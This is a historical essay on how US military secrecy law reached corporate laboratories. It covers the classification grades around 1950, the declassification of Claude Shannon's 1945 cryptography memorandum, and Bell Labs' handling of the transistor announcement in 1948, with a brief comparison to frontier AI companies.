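# Corporate Research Laboratories and Military Secrecy, from Bell Labs to Frontier AI Companies

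## What classification is and how it reaches a private company

Corporate research laboratories are scientific organisations that private companies own and run, usually to improve their own products. During the Second World War and the Cold War, several American laboratories, above all Bell Telephone Laboratories, made discoveries that the armed services wanted for weapons and sometimes wanted kept secret. The companies had to decide what to publish, what to withhold and what to do under government contract at restricted sites. Since 2024, the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models have taken on defence work and face similar decisions. A company's freedom to choose depends largely on secrecy law, which in the United States developed around the government's own documents and applies to private research only in certain circumstances.

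Classification is a government decision that only approved people may see a piece of information, with penalties for disclosure. An official makes the decision and assigns a grade, which governs who may read the document, where they may keep it and how they may send it. Neither rank nor authorship alone gives anyone a right to read it. Under the rules of the early 1950s, an agency head had to authorise any release outside the executive branch, even to the person or firm that had produced the information.

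### The grades around 1950

The American grades began as army and navy markings, and President Franklin Roosevelt backed them with an order in March 1940. Quist traces their later history in *Security Classification of Information*. Roosevelt's order covered Secret, Confidential and Restricted without defining any of them. The United States added Top Secret in 1944, under an agreement that matched American grades to British ones, and President Harry Truman included it in an order in February 1950. In September 1951 he replaced that order with *Executive Order 10290*, which defined all four grades and extended them, in peacetime, to every department of the executive branch.

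President Dwight Eisenhower cut the four grades to three in *Executive Order 10501*, which he signed on 5 November 1953 and which took effect on 15 December.

| Grade | Truman's test, 1951 | Eisenhower's test, from December 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Disclosure would or could cause exceptionally grave danger to national security | Disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage to the nation, such as leading to war |
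| Secret | The information needs extraordinary protection | Disclosure could do serious damage, for example by compromising important defence technology |
| Confidential | The information needs careful protection, because disclosure might harm national security | Disclosure could prejudice the nation's defence interests |
| Restricted | The information needs protection against unauthorised use, and is typically for official use only | No longer a grade |

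Restricted had been the least strict of the four grades. An agency head could let staff discuss the agency's own Restricted matters over an ordinary telephone, which Truman allowed for no other grade. Restricted had also covered many documents. According to *Effect of Presidential Directive on Classification*, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission's Santa Fe office estimated that their stock of classified documents fell from about 50 million in mid-1953 to about 18 million at the end of the year, and they attributed much of the drop to the end of the Restricted grade. These are rough estimates from a single weapons office.

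### The routes into a company

Truman's and Eisenhower's classification orders covered "official information", which a telephone engineer whose employer funds his work does not ordinarily produce. Quist adds that an executive order binds mainly the executive agencies. An official who violates such an order risks a reprimand or the loss of his job, while criminal penalties have to come from statutes such as the espionage laws. Secrecy can therefore bind a private firm only if something connects the firm's work to the government or Congress has made a special rule. Six routes mattered during the Cold War, and only some of them required government money.

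The plainest way for classification to reach a private company is through a clause in a government contract. A firm that took defence work also accepted the customer's secrecy rules. Roosevelt's 1940 order already counted as a military installation any commercial establishment that developed or made arms for the army or navy, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons from 1947, imposed its security regulations on firms through its contracts. Such secrecy could cover objects as well as papers. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), described the case of Conductron, a Michigan firm that made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles were classified Confidential, apparently because laboratory analysis could have revealed how they responded to radar. By June 1970 the firm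 had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap awaiting destruction, and it was telling the Air Force that the material would be ideal for certain commercial uses, such as antenna design. The Air Force faced a bill of around $650,000 to destroy the waste accumulated at various sites, and it declassified the tiles that September.

Clearance is official permission for a person or a company site to handle classified information. Eisenhower limited access to people whose duties required it and whom officials had found trustworthy, and he limited storage to places with secure facilities. A firm that wanted classified work therefore had to satisfy the government about its staff and its buildings. Clearance usually came with a contract, but after Congress rewrote the atomic energy law in 1954, private companies could see some categories of nuclear information without working for the government if they accepted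 the Commission's rules. The restrictions that come with clearance apply to the information the government provides. They do not by themselves make the firm's other research secret, although an engineer who has seen classified material can have difficulty keeping it out of his later work.

Nuclear information is the main exception, because it can be secret even if a company has no government contract, clearance or funding. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission chooses to release. Restricted Data is separate from the Restricted grade of classification, as Truman's 1951 order pointed out, and it remained after that grade was abolished. Unlike other information, which is open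 until an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone has the idea until an official releases it. Lawyers and officials came to describe it as "born classified".

It was doubtful from the start whether Congress meant this to cover a company working alone. The Commission asked the Justice Department in 1947, and Attorney General Tom Clark replied that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work. He also admitted that applying the law to such work was "not lacking in difficulties" and suggested an amendment to settle the matter. The Commission passed his letter to the responsible committee in Congress, which did nothing. The question hardly arose through the 1950s because nearly everyone doing nuclear research worked under a Commission contract or access agreement.

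In 1960, several American companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a machine for producing the uranium used in bombs. This raised the question of whether secrecy rules covered private research done without government data. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission noted in June that the access rules would not cover a firm that did not want the government's data, but by November they had changed their minds and proposed to cover such firms. Some companies objected to the draft, questioning both the secrecy and the government's claim to their technical data. The Commission responded by adding that the terms applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired", and the rule took effect in April 1961. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department historian who reconstructed these events for the House Committee on Government Operations, observed that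 the Commission had asserted control over private research by implication, without stating the principle. The episode is the clearest case in the Committee's record of officials extending secrecy to work that companies proposed to do without government information.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allowed the Patent Office, at a defence agency's request, to withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret, regardless of who had paid for the work. The Office could do this only after the inventor had applied for a patent.

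Export control also applies regardless of who paid for the work. It requires a licence before certain goods or technical data go abroad, but it does not make information secret at home. According to *National Security Controls and Scientific Information* (Relyea, 1982), a briefing for Congress, the Commerce Department read the Export Control Act of 1949 broadly enough to include basic scientific research. Scientists who posted unclassified papers to colleagues overseas had to mark the envelope "Export license not required". After protests, the department let such mailings through if the sender had no "commercial" connections, so the concession as worded offered little to a company laboratory. Officials later extended the idea of an export to conversation. In February 1980, shortly before the American Vacuum Society was to hold a small meeting on magnetic bubble devices, the department warned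 it that speaking about them to foreigners inside the United States counted as exporting technical data. The society withdrew its invitations to the Hungarian, Polish and Soviet participants.

The remaining route is an informal request, in which an official asks a firm to withhold something and the firm decides whether to comply. It requires no money or contract and has no legal force. In November 1954 the Commerce Secretary created the Office of Strategic Information to encourage "voluntary efforts" to keep unclassified but strategically useful data from hostile countries. Nobody clearly defined what counted as strategic, and Relyea judges the results uneven and sometimes unfair. Scientists and the press complained to a House subcommittee, which pressed for the office to be abolished, and it was in 1957. Voluntary silence could also reveal that research had become secret. In April 1940 American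 physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing work on nuclear fission that might help Germany. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists were no longer publishing in the journals, concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

### Results made on the company's own money

Outside nuclear work, the government therefore could not easily classify a company's result without its consent if the company had paid for the work itself and used no classified information. Officials knew this, and Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, told a Senate committee in 1946 that the Espionage Act did not prohibit the communication of militarily valuable information "discovered or developed by private persons". According to Relyea, people who worked without government affiliation or money in the decades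 that followed were mostly free to publish as they wished, with exceptions for atomic energy, patents and exports.

For most of the period, this freedom rested on the phrase "official information" and not on any express ban. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it or the work drew on classified information the developer had already seen. President Ronald Reagan's 1982 order applied to information "owned by, produced by or for, or... under the control of" the government, as Quist quotes it. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a guide to classification decisions under that order, lists government control as one of three conditions that information must meet before officials may classify it.

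The exception for prior access left a laboratory well protected if it did no government work. But in a laboratory that did a great deal, such as Bell Labs, the same people might work on a radar contract in the morning and on the company's own research in the afternoon, and it could be difficult to show that the research owed nothing to the contract. Such a laboratory also did not want to offend the government, its customer, so informal requests carried weight even though they had no legal force.

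### The companies

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the country's telephone service as a regulated near-monopoly. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made the equipment, and Bell Telephone Laboratories, which AT&T set up in 1925, did research for both. The group was known as the Bell System. Telephone revenue paid for research on a scale that few firms could match. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* describes an organisation large enough to put physicists, chemists, metallurgists and circuit engineers on a single problem, and closely tied to the needs of the telephone network. Managers decided how far scientists could take their research. When Karl Jansky traced radio static to interstellar space in 1932, founding radio astronomy, they barred him from pursuing it.

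The company did, however, publish a good deal of its research. It had published the *Bell System Technical Journal* since 1922, and the physicist Clinton Davisson won a Nobel Prize in 1937 for experiments he had done there on the wave behaviour of electrons. This openness helped the firm recruit. Walter Brattain first heard of the laboratory through the journal's survey articles, and Davisson's work attracted William Shockley. Both men later helped invent the transistor.

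AT&T was also a major military supplier. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) found that the company had played down its very large contribution to the war. By 1949 its president, Leroy Wilson, was complaining that it already carried a heavy load of defence work. In January of that year the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit to split Western Electric from the rest of the company, which ended in the consent decree of 1956. Wilson worried that taking on the management of a nuclear weapons laboratory for the government would count against the company in court. Furman wrote for that laboratory while AT&T still managed it, and she tends to credit the company with public spirit, but the correspondence she cites documents Wilson's worry well. AT&T was thus legally free to publish the work it had paid for, but had several reasons to consult the military first.

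A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, is a private firm that trains the most capable artificial intelligence models. Training means running a very large quantity of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good. The weights cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without knowing how the company made it. By contrast, a rival in the early 1950s could own a transistor and read every paper on it and still lack the know-how to manufacture another. Because weights are so easy to copy and use, many of these firms keep them on their own or rented machines and sell access over the internet, while others publish weights for anyone to download.

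## Shannon's secret cryptography report of 1945 and its publication in 1949

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and electrical engineer, joined Bell Labs in 1941 and spent the war there on military problems. These included secret communication and fire control, the calculation of where to aim a gun at a moving aircraft. By the end of the war, his work on secret communication had led him to a general theory of ciphers. The theory was classified when he wrote it, and Bell Labs published it in its own journal four years later.

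### The speech system and the memorandum

Bell Labs developed the SIGSALY system for the Army so that leaders in Washington and London could talk by radio without the Germans understanding them. It entered service in July 1943. A vocoder reduced the speaker's voice to a dozen slowly changing signals. Fifty times a second the machine measured each signal, rounded it to one of six levels, and added a random number from 0 to 5, subtracting six if the sum was six or more. The random numbers came from phonograph records made in matching pairs, one for each end of the link, and operators destroyed the records after use. The receiving machine subtracted the same random numbers and rebuilt the voice. Shannon checked that the method of encipherment was sound, but he did not design the system.

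The check raised the general question of whether an enemy with unlimited time could learn anything from a message masked with random numbers. Shannon answered it in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, a Bell Labs memorandum of more than a hundred pages dated 1 September 1945, the day before Japan signed its surrender. He did not mention SIGSALY and dealt mainly with written text, but he expected that his methods could be extended to "the special characteristics of speech secrecy systems".

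The memorandum went to sixteen colleagues, including Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, whose 1920s papers on telegraph signals had laid the groundwork for a theory of information. Nyquist had also written an internal memorandum on ciphers and the redundancy of language in May 1944, which Shannon cited. The cover lists a Bell Labs case number and no government contract, so it does not show who paid for the work. Whoever paid, Shannon had been checking a secret Army system, and the secrecy rules for such work could easily extend to theory that grew out of it.

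On the surviving cover, someone has crossed out "Secret", and the pages are marked with the lower grade, Confidential. Other markings on the cover must have been added after 1945. One is a warning under sections 793 and 794 of Title 18 of the US Code, numbers that Congress gave the espionage laws only in 1948. Another sets a timetable for downgrading under a Defense Department directive of the early 1960s. At least one copy therefore seems to have kept its classified markings long after Shannon published the contents.

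### Perfect secrecy

In Shannon's model, the sender and receiver share a key exchanged by some safe means, such as a messenger. The key selects one of the system's ways of turning messages into cryptograms. The enemy intercepts the cryptogram and knows everything about the system except which key the sender chose. Shannon defended this assumption as cautious and, in military work, realistic, since spies, prisoners and captured equipment would sooner or later reveal any system.

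Before the enemy intercepts anything, he can give each possible message M a probability, P(M), based on what he knows about the sender. After he intercepts a cryptogram E, he can work out a new probability, P(M|E), meaning the probability of M given E. Shannon defined perfect secrecy as the case in which the two are equal for every message and every cryptogram:

P(M|E) = P(M)

Under perfect secrecy, the enemy learns nothing about the message by intercepting the cryptogram. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, this is the same as requiring that every message be equally likely to produce any given cryptogram.

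If there are n possible messages, perfect secrecy requires at least n keys. A single key must turn different messages into different cryptograms, or the receiver could not decipher them, so there are at least n cryptograms. Every message must be able to produce each of these cryptograms. Otherwise, an enemy who intercepted a cryptogram could rule out any message that could not have produced it. A key turns a given message into only one cryptogram, so producing all of them from that message takes at least n keys.

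Shannon also expressed the limit in terms of uncertainty, which he measured with the formula

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum runs over all of them. A certain outcome gives zero, and a fair coin toss gives one unit when the logarithm has base 2. This unit is now called the bit; Shannon called it an "alternative" in 1945. Write H(M) for the uncertainty about the message and H(K) for the uncertainty about the key, both before any interception. An enemy who holds the cryptogram and then learns the key also knows the message, so he cannot be more uncertain about the message than he is about the key. Nor does interception, on average, make him more uncertain about the key than he was at first, although a particular cryptogram can do so. His uncertainty about the message after interception is therefore at most H(K). Perfect secrecy requires it still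 to be H(M), which gives

H(M) ≤ H(K)

The key must carry at least as much uncertainty as the message that it protects.

A cipher that meets this limit had been public since 1926, when the AT&T engineer Gilbert Vernam described it in an engineering journal. The sender numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and adds a letter of key to each letter of the message, starting again from 0 after 25. If the key is random, as long as the message and never reused, this is the one-time pad. A cryptogram could then stand for any message of the same length, because exactly one key matches it to each message and all keys are equally likely. SIGSALY applied the same principle to speech, with six levels instead of 26 letters.

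The disadvantage is that the sender must deliver as much key in advance as he will later send in messages. Shannon suggested reserving such systems for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or for cases with very few possible messages. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", two keys are enough. One enciphers "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and the other does the reverse. He also showed how to use less key when the enemy knows the statistics of the language. The sender first compresses the text by removing its predictable part, then enciphers the rest, so he uses key only for the information the message contains.

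### How many letters give the message away

Most ciphers use a short key for a long text and so cannot be perfectly secret. Shannon asked how much text the enemy must intercept before only one reading remains plausible, and called this amount the unicity distance. To demonstrate this, he opened a book at random and enciphered a passage beginning "creases to" with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. He then used tables of English letter frequencies to calculate the probability of each reading. After three letters the correct reading had a probability of about 11 per cent, and a wrong one had 44 per cent. After four letters the correct reading led by 55 per cent to 43, and after five it was the only one left.

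The enemy can narrow the field in this way because English is redundant, meaning that much of any text is predictable from the rest. Shannon estimated its redundancy at about 50 per cent. As evidence, he pointed out that a reader can usually restore a passage with all its vowels deleted, though vowels make up about 40 per cent of the letters. He estimated the redundancy of Basic English, which has a vocabulary of 850 words, at about 70 per cent. He thought *Finnegans Wake* much less redundant, since it is hard to guess even one missing letter in it.

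For many ciphers, the unicity distance is roughly the uncertainty of the key divided by the redundancy per letter. In a simple substitution, every letter of the alphabet has a fixed substitute, so there are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. The uncertainty of the key is therefore 88.4 bits. A common modern estimate of English redundancy is 3.2 bits per letter, which gives a unicity distance of about 28 letters.

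Shannon used decimal digits, each worth about 3.3 bits, and a lower estimate of redundancy. In the memorandum's opening summary, he wrote that the logarithm of 26! was about 20 and that the solution became unique at about 30 letters. Whitfield Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon’s A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, pointed out that the logarithm is about 27. Diffie, who helped invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s, left the error in the clean edition of the memorandum that he prepared. Dividing the correct logarithm by the redundancy gives considerably more letters than the roughly 30 that Shannon gave.

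| Estimate for simple substitution | Key | Redundancy per letter | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern figures | 88.4 bits | 3.2 bits | About 28 |
| Shannon's summary, with the slip | 20 digits | 0.7 digits | About 30 |
| The same division, with the slip corrected | 26.6 digits | 0.7 digits | About 38 |
| Shannon's fuller calculation | Only the part of the key in use | 0.7 digits | About 27 |
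| Shannon's trials on actual cryptograms | | | Between 22 and 30 |

The answer of 27 letters is better than 38 because a short message does not use every letter of the alphabet, so it does not depend on the whole key. In 27 letters of English, about 12 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have usually not appeared. Their substitutes do not affect the reading, and they account for nearly 9 of the 26.6 digits. Dividing the remaining 18 by 0.7 gives about 25 letters, and Shannon made a small correction because the first letters of a passage are harder to predict than later ones. The modern division comes close to his figure partly by luck, because it counts the whole key but also assumes a higher redundancy, which offsets most of the difference.

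In trials that did not depend on this arithmetic, Shannon reported that a cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always had one solution, while for one of 22 letters it was usually easy to find several. He also used the unicity distance to judge disputed decipherments, such as claims to have found hidden messages in Shakespeare. A solution is trustworthy if the text is much longer than the unicity distance and suspect if the text is shorter.

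### Ciphers that are hard to break

A unique solution may still be very difficult to find. Shannon estimated that an electronic device testing one substitution key every microsecond would need about 3 × 10¹² years, though the exact value of 26! gives a figure nearer 6 × 10¹². Yet people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper, because they can test one letter at a time and discard enormous numbers of keys at each step. Shannon calculated that just counting the letters in a 200-letter cryptogram removes 12 digits of uncertainty about the key, nearly half of the total.

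He proposed two defences. Diffusion spreads the regularities of the language over long stretches of the cryptogram, so that the enemy needs a great deal of text to detect them. Confusion makes the relation between those regularities and the key so complicated that the enemy cannot work out the key piece by piece. Shannon thought a designer could achieve both by alternating simple operations, such as substituting letters and adding neighbouring ones together. He also set what he called the acid test, which was how hard it is to find the key given a sample of the message and the matching cryptogram. A cipher with a small key that fails this test is weak, because an enemy can usually guess some of the words in a message.

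Shannon's advice on diffusion, confusion and the testing of ciphers was the part of the memorandum most useful to a foreign cipher service, because it could have helped another government build better ciphers. The theorems on perfect secrecy would not have helped anyone read American messages, and Shannon assumed in any case that the enemy knew the system.

### From the memorandum to the journal

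Bell Labs published Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in October 1949. Shannon wrote in a footnote that the material had appeared in a confidential report, "A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography", which had now been declassified. He did not say who had declassified it or why. Some reprints of the footnote date the report to September 1946, a year later than the date on its cover. The report's number is 45-110-02 in History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* but 45-110-92 on the cover in Diffie's edition.

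The open 1949 paper included the theorems on perfect secrecy, the unicity distance, confusion and diffusion. Diffie found that the memorandum contains everything in that paper and much of what Shannon had published in 1948, and has about twice as many words as the 1949 paper. The largest omission was the long opening on language and the measurement of information. Shannon had already published that material in the same journal, as part of "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" (July and October 1948), and could refer to it. The 1949 paper also omits a section on compound Vigenère ciphers, which add several repeating keys of different lengths to a message.

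Some of the material that Shannon reused in the 1948 paper had no obvious connection with military secrets, such as the strings of letters and words he had composed to show how statistics alone can imitate English. He opened a book at random, copied a letter, opened the book at another page, read on until he met that letter again, and copied the one that followed it. Repeating this gave text with the right frequencies for pairs of letters, and doing the same with whole words gave something close to English. These examples had been stamped Confidential because the whole memorandum was.

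*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* also contains a few additions, a small exception to Diffie's finding that the memorandum already contained everything in the paper. In 1945 Shannon had divided secrecy systems into those that conceal the existence of a message, such as invisible ink, and "true" ciphers, which conceal only its meaning. The paper added a third type, the privacy system, which anyone with the right equipment can undo. One example is scrambling speech by inverting its frequencies. Shannon also compared a cipher to a noisy telephone line, because the unknown key distorts the message for the enemy much as random noise distorts a signal.

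The most important change was in how Shannon framed cryptography. In 1945 he presented a mathematical theory of cryptography and introduced his measure of information because he needed it for that theory. In the first sentence of the 1949 paper, he called cryptography "an interesting application of communication theory".

### Whether information theory came out of cryptography

Diffie argues that Shannon developed information theory through his work on cryptography, although the published papers suggest that he first developed a theory of communication for a telephone company and then applied it to ciphers. Diffie points to the memorandum's early pages, where Shannon builds up the ideas of information theory to support cryptography, and to a footnote announcing "a forthcoming memorandum on the transmission of information". Neil Sloane and Aaron Wyner left the memorandum out of their edition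 of Shannon's collected papers. Sloane told Diffie that they had judged everything in it to be in the 1948 and 1949 papers. Diffie accepts that this is close to the truth but considers it a poor reason to omit the first version of such important work. Sloane's reply does not address whether cryptography or information theory came first.

Shannon recalled that his wartime ideas on communication and cryptography developed at the same time and "were so close together you couldn’t separate them". The memorandum supports this. When Shannon explains how little key a perfect system can use, he appeals to "the methods used in the 'Information' paper", which suggests that some version of that paper already existed. His interest in communication predated his work on ciphers. In February 1939 he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who had taught him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that he had been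 studying the general properties of systems for transmitting intelligence, including telephony, radio and television.

Diffie is right that the first long account of Shannon's measure of information was in a paper about secrecy, but this does not show that the theory came out of cryptography. The 1945 memorandum does not contain the best-known result of the 1948 paper, that a noisy channel can carry messages with as few errors as the sender likes if the rate stays below a certain limit. One concept does seem to have passed from cryptography to communication theory. Shannon used the word "equivocation" in 1945 for an enemy's remaining uncertainty after intercepting a cryptogram, and in 1948 for a receiver's remaining uncertainty after noise has corrupted a signal. The evidence fits Shannon's account of parallel work better than the idea that one theory simply led to the other.

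### What the delay cost, and who read the paper

The secrecy did little harm inside Bell Labs. The people most likely to use the theory in communications engineering were on the 1945 memorandum's circulation list, and they could apply its general ideas to unclassified work. It is less clear whether classification held back information theory outside the company. Shannon published the general theory in 1948, more than a year before the paper on ciphers. In 1945 he had not yet written the memorandum he had promised on the general theory, so he probably spent part of the intervening time simply writing.

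The four-year delay in publishing Shannon's work on cryptography could have harmed few people outside governments, because hardly anyone did open research on ciphers in the 1940s. Government cryptographers could obtain the memorandum itself; one of the two typescripts that Diffie worked from came from the library of the National Security Agency, the American code-making and code-breaking service. Classification also could not stop a capable rival from proving the central theorem independently. According to later Russian accounts, the Soviet engineer Vladimir Kotelnikov proved in a 1941 report, also secret, that an unbreakable cipher needs a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

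The open paper had more lasting influence than the secret report. Wikiwand's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, describes it as the foundation of secret-key cryptography, including Horst Feistel's work at IBM, the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s and its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard. These ciphers do repeat simple steps of the kind Shannon recommended for confusion and diffusion. But about two decades passed before a company built on the paper in this way, and by then the National Security Agency was taking a close interest in what IBM made public.

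The memorandum remained little known even after the government had released its contents. Diffie borrowed the agency's typescript decades before he edited it, but he did almost nothing with it for thirty years because he thought it was the 1948 paper with extra examples. The government did not declassify the SIGSALY machine until 1976, 27 years after Shannon published his account of why such a system was secure.

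## The transistor is shown to the military before its announcement, December 1947 to June 1948

Two Bell Labs physicists built the transistor in December 1947, in research that AT&T paid for itself. The military therefore had a less obvious reason to classify it than Shannon's theory of ciphers, which grew out of a check on a secret Army system. But the transistor amplified electrical signals without a vacuum tube, so it had clear uses in military radio. Bell Labs kept it secret for six months, mainly to protect its patents. A week before showing the device to reporters, Bell Labs showed it to a group of officers and deliberately did not ask them whether it should stay secret.

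| Date | Event | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 1947 | The device amplifies signals at audio frequencies | Walter Brattain's laboratory notebook |
| 23 December 1947 | Brattain and his colleagues demonstrate it to managers | A notebook entry dated the next day |
| 6 May 1948 | Managers issue written rules on who may receive reports | Internal memorandum |
| May 1948 | Staff vote on a name | Internal memorandum |
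| 17 June 1948 | Bell Labs files the main patent application | The patent |
| 23 June 1948 | Ralph Bown briefs military officers | Later histories, and Brattain's memory that it was a week before the press conference |
| 30 June 1948 | Bell Labs holds a press conference in New York | Newspapers |
| 15 July 1948 | *Physical Review* prints the first scientific reports | The journal |
| 3 October 1950 | The Patent Office grants the patent | The patent |

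### A working amplifier

Telephone engineers in the 1940s amplified signals with vacuum tubes, in which a weak signal controls a stream of electrons flowing from a heated filament through a vacuum. Tubes were bulky and fragile, and they used a lot of power. After the war, William Shockley led a Bell Labs group that looked for a replacement made from a semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts electricity less well than a metal. He had designed an amplifier in which an external electric field would control the current, but it did not work. In 1946 John Bardeen, a theoretical physicist in the group, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. Walter Brattain, the group's expert on surfaces, tested the idea.

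*The Surface State Job* (Laws, 2022) describes the last month of the work. In November 1947 the chemist Robert Gibney helped Brattain neutralise the trapped electrons with a drop of conducting liquid, and by 21 November Brattain had an amplifier that worked only at very low frequencies. He and Bardeen then found that they could amplify without the liquid. Bardeen calculated that two metal contacts set very close together would work better. Brattain glued gold foil around the edge of a plastic wedge, slit the foil at the tip with a razor blade, and used a spring to press the wedge against a piece of germanium. This gave him two contacts about the width of a sheet of paper apart. On 16 December the device amplified a signal about a hundredfold at audio frequencies.

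The two gold contacts were the emitter and the collector, and a third contact on the back of the germanium was the base. A small positive voltage on the emitter put holes into the germanium. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it moves through the crystal like a positive charge. The collector's negative voltage drew the holes across the narrow gap between the gold contacts. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor*, this raised the conductivity of the germanium just beneath the collector, which increased the current there. That current flowed through a high resistance, so a small change in the signal at the emitter produced a much larger change in voltage at the output.

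Shockley arranged a demonstration for Bell Labs managers on the afternoon of 23 December. Brattain connected a microphone and headphones to the device, and people spoke over it. Brattain wrote in his notebook that there was "no noticeable change in quality", according to PBS's *Walter Brattain* (1999). He dated the entry 24 December, which probably explains why some later accounts, including one by Nokia, which now owns Bell Labs, put the demonstration on Christmas Eve.

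### Six months of company secrecy

Brattain had become cautious even before the final device worked. In *Walter Brattain*, an interview with the historian Charles Weiner (1974), he recalled telling the colleagues in his car pool about the low-frequency amplifier as they drove home after the November experiment. The next night he swore them all to secrecy.

Mervin Kelly, the laboratory's executive vice president, gave the formal order for secrecy. According to *True Genius*, a biography of Bardeen (Hoddeson, 2002), Kelly imitated the procedures of the wartime atomic bomb project, declared the invention "Bell Labs confidential" and gave the work the code name Surface States Project. The book cites a letter that the patent attorney Harry Hart wrote in 1964, so this part of the story depends on a memory sixteen years old. Bardeen's wife, Jane, had told her parents about the invention, and on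 1 January 1948 she wrote again to ask them to keep it confidential until the lawyers had made the patent arrangements. The secrecy was commercial, and "confidential" here did not refer to the government classification of that name.

Bell Labs already had a routine for checking publications. Brattain recalled that whenever someone published a paper, the Patent Department received notice and had a chance to write a patent covering it. In countries that belonged to the international patent convention, the company could still apply for a certain time after the paper appeared. In the 1930s Oliver Buckley, later the laboratory's president, held back an article on Brattain's work on copper-oxide rectifiers to protect the company from publishing too soon. The article appeared in 1941, about five years after the editor first proposed it.

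The rules on the transistor spread by word of mouth until 6 May, when a memorandum set out who should receive the growing number of reports. Gordon Teal, a Bell Labs chemist, later complained that for some months few people even inside the laboratory had known about the device, and that he had struggled to win support for making it from single crystals of germanium. Brattain replied that a large group had known, including the engineer H. S. Black, who was measuring its noise and frequency response. He blamed Teal's difficulties on Shockley, who did not see the need for single crystals, and on Teal's own reluctance to share ideas.

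The delay also gave rivals time to make the same discovery. Bray (1997), who had worked on germanium at Purdue University, confirms that Bardeen and Brattain feared losing priority to his group. At the American Physical Society meeting in New York in January 1948, the Purdue physicist Seymour Benzer told Brattain that someone should put a second contact close to the first and measure the voltage around it. Brattain, who had already done this experiment with Bardeen, said that it might be a very good one and walked away. In Paris, Heinrich Welker and Herbert Mataré were developing a similar germanium device and applied for a patent on 13 August. Brattain later dismissed their claim, but the historian Kai Handel thought that any laboratory with high-purity germanium and experience of point contacts would probably have tried two contacts close together.

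The device still had no public name in the spring. Brattain and Bardeen disliked names ending in "tron", and in May the engineer John Pierce suggested "transistor" to Brattain. A vacuum tube works by transconductance, in which an input voltage controls an output current. Pierce reasoned that the new device worked the opposite way, by "transresistance", and Brattain wanted a word that matched "varistor" and "thermistor", which were existing components. Managers and technical staff then chose from about half a dozen names, including "semiconductor triode" and "iotatron". The ballot gave a slightly different derivation, from "transconductance" or "transfer" and "varistor", according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* (2022).

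Patent work took up much of the period. Shockley had told Bardeen and Brattain separately that he could claim the whole invention with a patent that began from his field-effect idea. The attorneys then found that Julius Lilienfeld, a physicist at Leipzig, had patented the field effect in 1930, so they based the application on the device that Bardeen and Brattain had built. Computer History Museum's *1947* gives the filing date as 17 June 1948, which was six days before Bell Labs showed the transistor to anyone outside the company. According to PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999), the company had its patents by the end of June, but the Patent Office did not grant this one until October 1950.

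### The briefing of 23 June

Brattain explained the company's reasoning to Weiner. The military had not paid for the work, and no contract obliged Bell Labs to report it. But the researchers knew that the device had military uses and thought it their duty to inform the Defense Department, a duty Brattain traced to the First World War. He admitted that the company also acted out of self-interest. The armed services could have complained if they had first read about the transistor in a newspaper, and the company was very anxious to avoid classification. He thought officers would be afraid to say no if Bell Labs asked them whether the device should be secret, so the company would instead tell them that the press would see the same demonstration a week later. Brattain said, "They had to take action if they wanted to stop it".

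According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), Ralph Bown, the director of research, showed a group of officers how the crystal amplified a signal more efficiently than a tube. He told them he was preparing the same demonstration for reporters, and he did not ask permission. PBS dates the meeting 23 June 1949, which must be an error for 1948, because the press conference took place on 30 June 1948 and PBS itself reports that the military had been informed by then. PBS also calls Kelly the president of Bell Labs, though he was still executive vice president. The only source it names is *Crystal Fire* (1997), a history of the transistor by Michael Riordan and Lillian Hoddeson.

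Hoddeson's own account in *True Genius* is harder to reconcile with this. In it, Bell Labs felt obliged to obtain a military release. Bardeen and Brattain sent their letter to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold it until the company had official word that the device would not be classified, which came in June. This implies that someone in government gave an answer, whereas PBS reports that nobody raised the question. For this passage Hoddeson cites the published letter and a 1959 *Time* article that quotes Brattain on the foolishness of most security restrictions, but no document that grants a release. The two versions may describe the same events if no objection arrived in the week after the briefing and Bardeen and Brattain treated the silence as clearance.

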